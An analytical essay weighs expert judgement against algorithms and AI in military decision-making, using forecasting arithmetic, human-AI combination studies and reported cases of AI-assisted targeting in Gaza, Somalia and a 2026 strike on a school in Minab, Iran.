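In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a method for predicting which Illinois prisoners would break parole. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as the type of offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were in his favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. By 1954, when the psychologist Paul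 Meehl published a book on the subject, about 20 studies had compared experts with simple formulas, and the formula did as well or better in all of them.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, extended the comparison of experts and formulas to 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The studies were about health and human behaviour, not battles, but two findings weaken the case for relying on a commander's experience. First, more experienced experts did little or no better against the formula than beginners did. Second, the experts in most of the studies had all the formula's data plus extra information, such as an interview. This rarely gave them an advantage, since extra information helps only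 people who can tell which parts of it matter.

Recht thinks the formula wins almost by definition. Suppose 70% of the units with a certain level of losses and supplies in past wars gave way within a day. A forecaster scored on average accuracy can't do better than to give every such unit a 70% chance of giving way, unless some further fact separates the units that will give way from those that won't.

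Meehl gave an example of such a fact. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has a broken leg this Friday should ignore the table. Likewise, a commander who learns that the bridge in front of the enemy brigade collapsed an hour ago should ignore the software's arrival time, which assumed that the bridge was standing. A feeling that this enemy is somehow different is a much weaker reason to ignore the software. Meehl's test for such feelings was to check how often the same person had been right before when feeling that way. The patrol's report of tracked vehicles near the southern ford falls somewhere in between. The noise could have come from a farm, but the report is a good reason to send someone to look.

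In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that experts are much better at knowing what to look for than at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' own observations did. Even a crude formula can do better than expert judgement. At the University of Oregon, Dawes gave equal weight to applicants' test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their previous college. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement, though he had comparable committee scores for only 23 of the 111 students.

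Commanders could use knowledge they cannot explain by expressing it as a rating. For example, after the evening radio call, a brigade commander could rate each battalion's exhaustion from one to five, and software could combine the ratings with losses, ammunition and hours without sleep. Grove and Meehl explicitly allow a skilled observer's rating as an input to a formula.

In the 1950s, Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli army score recruits on six separate traits, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. He recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and that the closed-eyes score did just as well. So intuition was useful once the interviewers had to collect the facts first.

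Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data. Recht adds that the future must also resemble the past, and notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades even though they stop working within years.

An LLM also differs from the formulas Meehl studied. The best of those formulas were based on counts of past outcomes, and a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. An LLM that forecasts an attack usually hasn't been fitted to the outcomes of past attacks, and it may give different answers to the same reports. Meehl's evidence is therefore a good reason to trust a program that predicts breakdowns from maintenance logs, but it has little bearing on whether to trust a chatbot's view of enemy intentions.

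### What happens when people and AI work together

Meehl compared people with formulas, but a commander usually has both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences with *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

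People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

In one experiment, people working alone spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews and the AI 73%, but together they spotted only 69%. With the same set-up, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

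Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 the agents had taken 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so it is not enough to conclude that combinations have become worse. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

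Comparing a person and software working together with the better of the two alone is rather harsh, because a headquarters often doesn't know in advance which will do better. Picking the better one afterwards also favours whichever was lucky in a small experiment. But where software already has a clearly better record than the staff at a task, the evidence suggests that an officer who second-guesses every answer will probably make the results worse.

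People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, as at Fort Polk, where officers devised the plan and software wrote it up. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Being able to question the AI may also help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed data on 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. Working alone, people got 55.5% of questions right, GPT-4o got 71%, and the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39%. Working with the weaker model still raised people's scores by an estimated 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for GPT-4o, and people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

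Riedl and Weidmann then looked at an older experiment with 1,621 people, in which some got a recommendation and an explanation from an AI but could not ask it anything. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. A commander who only reads a finished document is closer to the people who had this AI help. The experiment used multiple-choice questions rather than staff papers, but its results are a reason to put questions to the software, or to an officer who has questioned it, before signing.

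The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI, so a brigade's best tactician may not be the right officer to question the software.

### Weighting two estimates

When the commander and the software each produce a number, there is a standard formula for combining them. Suppose the commander of the brigade at the river needs to know when the enemy's main force will arrive. In the past the commander's estimates have missed by about 6 hours and the software's by about 4, and neither tends to be early or late. (These are standard deviations: square the misses, average them and take the square root.) The best weight for the commander's estimate is

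w = (m² − r·c·m) / (c² + m² − 2·r·c·m)

where *c* is the commander's typical error, *m* is the machine's, and *r* is the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. The software's estimate gets the rest of the weight, 1 − *w*.

If the errors are independent, *w* is 16 ÷ 52, or 0.31. The typical error of the combined estimate is the square root of 36 × 16 ÷ 52, or about 3.3 hours, which is smaller than the more accurate forecaster's typical error. If the commander expects the enemy at 14:00 and the software predicts 20:00, the combined estimate is about 18:10. But the reserve should be ready well before then, because if the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a one in six chance that the enemy arrives before 14:50.

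Now suppose the commander reads the software's estimate before forming a view, and so begins to make the same mistakes. The table shows the effect if the commander's typical error stays at 6 hours.

| Correlation between the errors | Commander's best weight | Error with the best weights | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 3.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.7 hours | 4.0 hours |
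| 0.50 | 0.14 | 3.9 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 0.67 | 0 | 4.0 hours | 4.6 hours |

At a correlation of 0.67, the commander's estimate adds nothing, and the staff might as well use the software's figure. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that averaging two forecasts helps only if their correlation is below the smaller error divided by the larger, here 4 ÷ 6. Above that point, as *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) explains, the commander's weight becomes negative. The commander's estimate of 14:00 would then push the best estimate later than the software's 20:00. No headquarters should use a negative weight, because doing so requires knowing the correlation very accurately.

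Reading the document first can do harm because people do not weigh advice perfectly. A commander who did would reach 18:10 without help, and the staff could use that answer. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was worth more, and too little when it was worth less. The staff also can't tell afterwards how much of the commander's answer came from the software.

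In practice nobody knows the exact errors or the correlation. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, correlations are so hard to estimate that forecasters often do better by ignoring them and weighting each source by its past accuracy. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that supposedly optimal weights often do worse than a plain average because uncertainty about the weights adds error.

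Rough weights usually add little error. If the staff gave the commander a weight of 0.31 when the correlation was really 0.67, the error would be 4.2 hours instead of 4.0. But a headquarters does need a log of who predicted what, and when, to tell roughly whose errors are larger.

### When to overrule a yes-or-no recommendation

A commander deciding whether to strike cannot average their own judgement with the software's recommendation, because the only options are to approve the target or reject it. If the software recommends a strike and the commander disagrees, overruling it either corrects a mistake or creates one. Overrides increase the number of right decisions only if more than half of them are right.

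Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. One officer overrules eight, correcting five mistakes but reversing three good recommendations, which leaves 92 correct decisions. Another overrules twenty, correcting eight mistakes but reversing twelve good recommendations, which leaves 86. An inquiry that examined only the software's errors would probably favour the second officer, because it would overlook the good recommendations each officer reversed.

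Some professionals do meet this standard. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm advising them. Adding further facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, helped researchers predict the better judges' decisions but not the weaker judges'. Perhaps the better judges were using these facts well, although the sample is small.

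The rule of one half applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a wrongful strike does nine times as much harm as a missed opportunity, cancelling recommended strikes is worthwhile as long as more than one cancellation in ten is right. By the same arithmetic, an officer who strikes against the software's advice should expect to be right more than nine times in ten.

Officers need a record of their overrides and what happened after each one to learn whether they meet either standard. The record will have gaps, because a cancelled strike often leaves no evidence of whether the target was valid.

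### Five checks and what they cost

The formula shows that a commander's view is most useful when it is accurate and its errors are independent of the software's. Five simple checks could make the view more accurate, its errors more independent, or both. Experiments support some of these checks, though none took place in a headquarters. The times below are rough estimates for a brigade staff.

Before opening the AI's document, the commander can take about five minutes to write down an estimate, a range and the main reason, using the map and conversations with subordinates. The best evidence for this comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which compared two arrangements. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. Separate judgements were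 more accurate in every dataset, because people were not good enough at telling right advice from wrong.

Combining the two judgements improves accuracy only if the officers are fairly accurate themselves. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time and each officer 70%, with unrelated errors. If an officer and the software judge separately and a second officer decides when they disagree, the result is right about 83% of the time, and the second officer is needed in 38 cases out of 100. If the officers are right less than two-thirds of the time, the software is more accurate alone.

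The commander should be free to write "I don't know" in the note. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 800 people in which AI advice cut the share of such answers by 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 17 points, or by 11 when something was at stake.

Headquarters can easily fall into the opposite habit. One US official told the reporter Brandi Vincent in September 2026 that staff are not allowed to bring in a product until they have run it through AI at least once. Staff learn to use the tools this way, but the boss has no view independent of the software unless staff also keep their earlier draft.

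**The commander then asks what would change that view**, spending another five or ten minutes naming something that, if true, would mean moving the reserve. In experiments published in 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people who wrote down reasons why their answer might be wrong became less overconfident. The commander can also ask the staff to check the answer, for example by finding out whether the southern ford has dried. It makes sense for people to keep the job of deciding what to check, since the models in MA-Bench were poor at working out what the commander still needed to know.

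**The staff can run a premortem on the plan.** In this method, which Klein developed, they assume that the operation has already gone badly, and each person writes down why. It takes 15 to 30 minutes. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found in 2010 that people who ran a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. Losing confidence helps only if the plan is weak, and the study did not show that premortems lead to better plans. Premortems are probably most useful when an AI draft looks so finished that nobody wants to criticise it.

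**Sending a subordinate to look** may take anything from one hour to most of a day and can put soldiers in danger, but it is the only one of the five options that brings in new facts from the ground. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong writes in his review *Combining Forecasts* that independent estimates come from different data or methods, and that combining them helps more as those differences grow. If a scout's estimate of the arrival time had a typical error of 3 hours, unrelated to the errors in the other two estimates, adding it would cut the combined error from 3.3 hours to 2.2.

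In 1944 and 1945, Field Marshal Montgomery sent young liaison officers to visit units at the front during the day and report to him in the evening, so he heard what someone he trusted had noticed as well as what the units had written down. Such a visit is worth making only if the officer can return before the commander decides and the report could change the decision.

A commander can **ask for a dissenting estimate**. An officer needs 30 to 60 minutes to write a serious case for another conclusion. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who genuinely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people assigned to play devil's advocate, so the commander should look first for someone who doubts the original estimate. An LLM can write a dissent in a minute, but it works from the same records as the original estimate and will miss whatever they leave out.

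Dissent also doesn't help if the commander ignores it. Israeli military intelligence set up a section to challenge its own assessments after the surprise attack of 1973, and that section still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023.

Four of the checks together take about one to two hours, so a staff with 23 hours to plan has time for them. A commander with ten minutes can write down a view and ask what would change it. A Patriot crew with one minute can do none of this. For decisions that fast, officers have to make the checks beforehand, when they choose which mode the system will run in and what it may do without human approval.

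### Learning a tool's habits, and losing them

Officers who use a program every day learn how it behaves. They may notice that its travel times are too short on wet roads, or that its prose becomes vaguer when it has few sources. Some of this could go in a handbook, but much of it is tacit, such as a sense that a paragraph reads oddly and needs checking. This knowledge seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring what the AI knew got better results with it, though they were no better at solving problems alone.

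An army can lose this knowledge when it changes models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work using Anthropic's models had moved to other companies' (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

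These may be real improvements, but Michael did not say whether users catch the new models' mistakes as often as they caught the old one's. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that updating an AI to be more accurate overall could temporarily make the people working with it less accurate, if the new version made mistakes in cases where they had learned to trust the old one.

Michael thinks the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. He has a point, because a headquarters with several models can keep working if it loses one, and can check one model's analysis against another's. However, each officer then gets less practice with each model. The second analysis may also be less independent than it looks, since Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

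CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that armies regularly certify units in the use of decision-support systems and share data on the systems' performance with the people who test them. A change of model would be a good reason to certify a unit again. Before the change, a staff could save fifty old summaries with the original reports and a list of what each summary left out. An officer could then give the same reports to the new model and see what it omits. If the contract allows it, the staff would learn more by running both models side by side for a few weeks.

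Some skill at working with AI may carry over from one model to the next, but Riedl and Weidmann's study could not measure how much because each participant used only one model. A model's track record does not carry over to its replacement. In the river example, the 4-hour error applies only to the old model, and the staff will not know the new model's error until it has made enough predictions to check.

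## What happened when AI helped choose targets in Gaza, Somalia and Iran?

A track record matters most in targeting, but it is also hardest to build there. Armies rarely publish which targets came from software, and they often never learn who was in a building they struck. Outsiders have to rely on anonymous insiders, officials who mostly talk about speed, and researchers who piece together casualty lists from photographs and local news.

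### Gaza and the question of where to set the bar

Israel's military acknowledges using the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to strike. In November 2023 the military described it on its website as a way to produce targets quickly. The system passes its recommendations to an analyst, and the stated goal was a complete match between machine and analyst. Aviv Kochavi, the military's chief of staff until January 2023, had said in an interview that the system generated 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas analysts used to find about 50 a year in Gaza. An analyst who checks independently will sometimes disagree with the machine, so a complete match is an odd goal for a safeguard. It would mean that either the machine makes no mistakes or the analyst has stopped looking for them.

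A second system, Lavender, marks people, and most public information about it comes from anonymous sources. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Sharing a chat group with a known militant raised the score, and so did changing phones or addresses often. At its peak the list held 37,000 names. Officers might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although a manual check of several hundred names had found about one in ten to be wrong. Another program signalled when a marked man had gone home, and aircraft often bombed him there with his family.

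The military denied much of this. It said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must check for themselves that each target is lawful. The Guardian reported on a 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that starts from a few known members of a group and finds others like them. He added that people made the decisions. Such software does predict who is a militant, so part of the dispute is about what to call it. The claim of 20-second checks is harder to judge because it rests on a few officers' memories. Without the approval logs, nobody outside the military can tell whether checks that short were normal or happened only in the worst weeks.

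One of Abraham's sources also told him that the length of the list kept changing because it depended on how the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cut-off score of 90 yields 20,000 names, of which 18,000 are right. Lowering the cut-off to 80 adds 15,000 names, of which 9,000 are right. The list's error rate rises from 10% to 23%, even though the software is unchanged, so the error rate found in a sample checked at the old cut-off no longer applies.

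In December 2024 the New York Times reported that within hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk five, and rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged to the paper that its rules had changed, but said it still obeyed the law.

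People set that limit, and it would have led to civilian deaths even if analysts had written every target list by hand. But an army with few names has few chances to use a generous limit, and a long list does less damage if officers are not allowed to bomb family homes. Arguing about whether the software or the rules were to blame is not very useful, because each increased the harm done by the other.

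Abraham's sources said the people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Anyone who knows Gaza could think of innocent reasons for such matches, since families pass phones on and people change address in a war when their homes are bombed. An officer could have raised these doubts about a particular name, but probably not in 20 seconds.

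### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) makes a crude comparison of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after AI arrived there. Namir Shabibi wrote it for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the US military introduced the project's computer vision in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

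| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 79 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

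Even a larger difference would not show that Maven caused it. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who headed American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept that the burden of proof "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers both strict and loose rules.

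Shabibi acknowledges this. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version he published with The Intercept, argues more narrowly, and fairly, that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. The figures cannot settle that either, since harm might have risen further without Maven.

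A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The military keeps secret which strikes used it and may not know itself, in which case it could not make the comparison either. One of its airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, which the military later accepted was a mistake. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. But when Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

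Manson reports that the first AI models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since engineers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven was about 60% accurate overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are also old, and they measure whether software can recognise an object, which is only the first step in deciding whether to attack it.

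In 2019, while American special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been in the vehicle, driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, two civilians died because Maven's detection, though correct, didn't show who was in the vehicle.

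### The pace of the war with Iran

In 2026 the US military ran much of its air campaign against Iran through Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

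In his prepared testimony to Congress in May, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in a matter of weeks. In September he put the period at 38 days, Harper reported. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Teams work in parallel and prepare many strikes in advance, so the interval doesn't show how long anyone looked at each file.

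Stanley also testified that the systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement he said the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two figures may describe different stages, but he did not define either. He told Congress that the question was no longer whether such warfare works. He gave no figure for mistaken strikes or civilian deaths, and did not mention Minab, where a school had become the best-known target of the war.

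The pace of the strikes did not bring victory. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He was criticising the commanders more than the software, which nobody had used to assess whether more strikes would change the Iranian government's mind.

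### How a school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war, missiles hit the school during lessons. Video, missile fragments and satellite images give a fairly clear picture of the attack. How the school came to be on a target list is much less certain, because nearly every account of that depends on unnamed officials.

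The error began in a database kept by the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which holds the military's authoritative records of foreign sites. Bloomberg reported that the entry still described the place as a Revolutionary Guard facility. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis from the month after the attack, also points to an old DIA coding and coordinates that nobody had rechecked. The Decoder reports that the replacement of ageing databases was running late, and that the military missed a note saying the site was a school. If so, somebody had noticed the mistake and written it down, but in a place where it did not stop the strike. The DIA did not directly address the flaws and said its analysts' work was thorough.

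Maven generates possible targets by cross-referencing open and secret sources, including the DIA's databases (Defense One, 2026). Combining sources corrects an outdated entry only if one of them contains the correct information and the software gives it enough weight. Otherwise the outdated entry reappears in a new file with a new date and a recommended weapon.

Satellite pictures could have exposed the error. They showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and a fair amount of public information indicated that a school was there. But someone had to compare recent pictures with older ones to notice the change, and it is unclear whether anybody asked for that comparison. Semafor's sources said a human review took place 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but reviewers who saw only the outdated file would have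 had little reason to doubt it.

Three sources told CNN that senior officers had also received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Reed's *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (2026). The targets went onto the strike list anyway, shortly before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds, from the same reporting, that the alerts appeared inside the Pentagon's own target-development platform and that officers bypassed them for "expediency". The claim that officers bypassed warnings is the most damaging one about the people involved and the least compatible with the idea that a machine misled them. But it comes from three anonymous sources, who may have had reasons to shift blame upwards.

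The staff had more to check than usual. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports, citing the Washington Post, that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war. Nobody has established whether the school was one of these late additions or had been on a list for years.

The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. A 2022 Pentagon plan had called for teams to help commanders understand where civilians lived and what they depended on, which is the kind of information that was wrong in the Minab file. Insiders told ProPublica about a loss of accountability after the cuts. A fuller staff would plausibly have noticed the school, but nobody has shown that the cuts removed anyone who would have checked this file.

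The school was hit at about 10:45 local time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Orenstein describes three impacts, Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, and the Associated Press (2026) says only that at least one American missile did. Bellingcat, a group that analyses public images, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk landing next to the school. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

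### Did the AI cause it?

Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. Semafor's sources agreed. Six months later, Bloomberg published a long investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, writes that the investigation found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI all contributed. His headline mentions only the last of these four causes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

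These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The wrong database entry existed before the software used it, so the strike did not depend on the software inventing anything. Armies made this kind of mistake long before they had AI, as NATO did when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But if Maven did in seconds what used to take an analyst hours, it also removed time that the analyst spent looking at the images, sometimes noticing things they had not been asked to look for.

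David Petraeus, the retired general who once led American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Pentagon officials insist that commanders decide on every strike. But he was giving an opinion, and he left the army in 2011. Even if he is right, almost everything in dispute remains unsettled, because that person could have studied the file for an hour or just glanced at a recommendation from a system that had been right all week.

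Claude, which then ran inside Maven, has received more attention than the evidence about it warrants. The New York Times reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Defense One described it as an add-on, because Maven could fuse data and assess damage before language models existed. No account has shown that Claude was used on the Minab file.

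Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. If one target in a thousand has a fault like Minab's, a campaign against 1,000 targets would hit one such place and a campaign against 13,000 would hit thirteen, even if the software makes no file worse than before. Nobody outside the military knows the true rate, and finding it would require systematic checks after the strikes.

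### The dead and the inquiry

Most counts of the dead are between 150 and 182. Early figures tended to be higher, and those published in the autumn cluster around 156.

| Source of the count | When published | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) | March | At least 165 civilians |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | March | At least 175 |
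| Iranian state media, in The New Arab | July | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Bloomberg, in Erfan | September | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| UN mission, in EconoTimes | October | 157 |
| O'Connor | November | 156, including 120 children |

Airwars spent months recording the victims' names and ages from public sources. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100. A list of names is stronger evidence than a total because others can check each entry.

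The UN mission also found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A court would need stronger proof to convict. The mission could not see the target file or question the officers who approved it, and much of the legal argument depends on what those officers knew and could have checked.

The American government has been slow to account for the strike on the school. On 7 March Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. CENTCOM then held on to it. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the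 intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. On 26 November O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

The delay affects learning as well as accountability, because armies learn from a failure by finding out which check failed. Each explanation of Minab calls for a different fix. If the DIA entry was the main problem, the military needs better records. If officers bypassed warnings, a rule that no strike can go ahead until someone has dealt with the warning will help more than better records.

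### Central Command's answer: more AI

CENTCOM worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the system before the inquiry became public, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. CENTCOM also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

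There is a good case for using more AI after a failure that involved AI. Comparing thousands of database entries with maps, school websites and new satellite pictures is repetitive work, and software does not get tired. The Decoder reports that targeting experts have suggested an automatic check against a service such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check might well have worked at Minab, because public information contradicted the file.

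The burden on analysts could be modest. Suppose 13 of 13,000 targets are really civilian sites, and the software catches 12 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Analysts would face about 660 flags over 38 days, or 17 a day, which is not many when a mistake may kill a hundred children. But only about one flag in 55 would be real, and analysts who have dismissed 54 false alarms could easily dismiss the real one too. CNN's sources described officers who had already bypassed genuine warnings at Minab.

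Public information can also be wrong. An anonymous amateur analyst on X misidentified a quarry in Yemen as an underground Houthi base, and days later a strike there reportedly killed eight people. 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts* reports CENTCOM's denial that it had relied on the posts. Whether or not they influenced that strike, such errors could mislead people who choose targets. An enemy could also list a barracks as a clinic on a public map. So when the map and the file conflict, someone should check again, but the conflict alone should not add or remove a target.

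CENTCOM's changes leave the original error in place because Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. Unless an analyst corrects the entry, the same mistake can return in the next file or in another system that uses the same records. A clean result may also make matters worse, because an officer who knows that the software looks for schools may take the absence of a flag as proof that there is no school, when it may mean only that the school has no website.

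Lewis thinks the main question is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies do not build them. CENTCOM has now asked for some, but it has not published any test of how many known schools and clinics the new version catches. It would be easy to test this by planting a few hundred out-of-date entries among real ones and counting how many the software and its users find. However, it is not obvious who would do the testing, because the Pentagon office meant to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

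### What local knowledge could have caught

Anyone who lived in Minab could have told the planners that the building was a girls' school. Most of what residents knew was not tacit, and the planners could have found it by searching in Persian, but nobody had put it into the right file.

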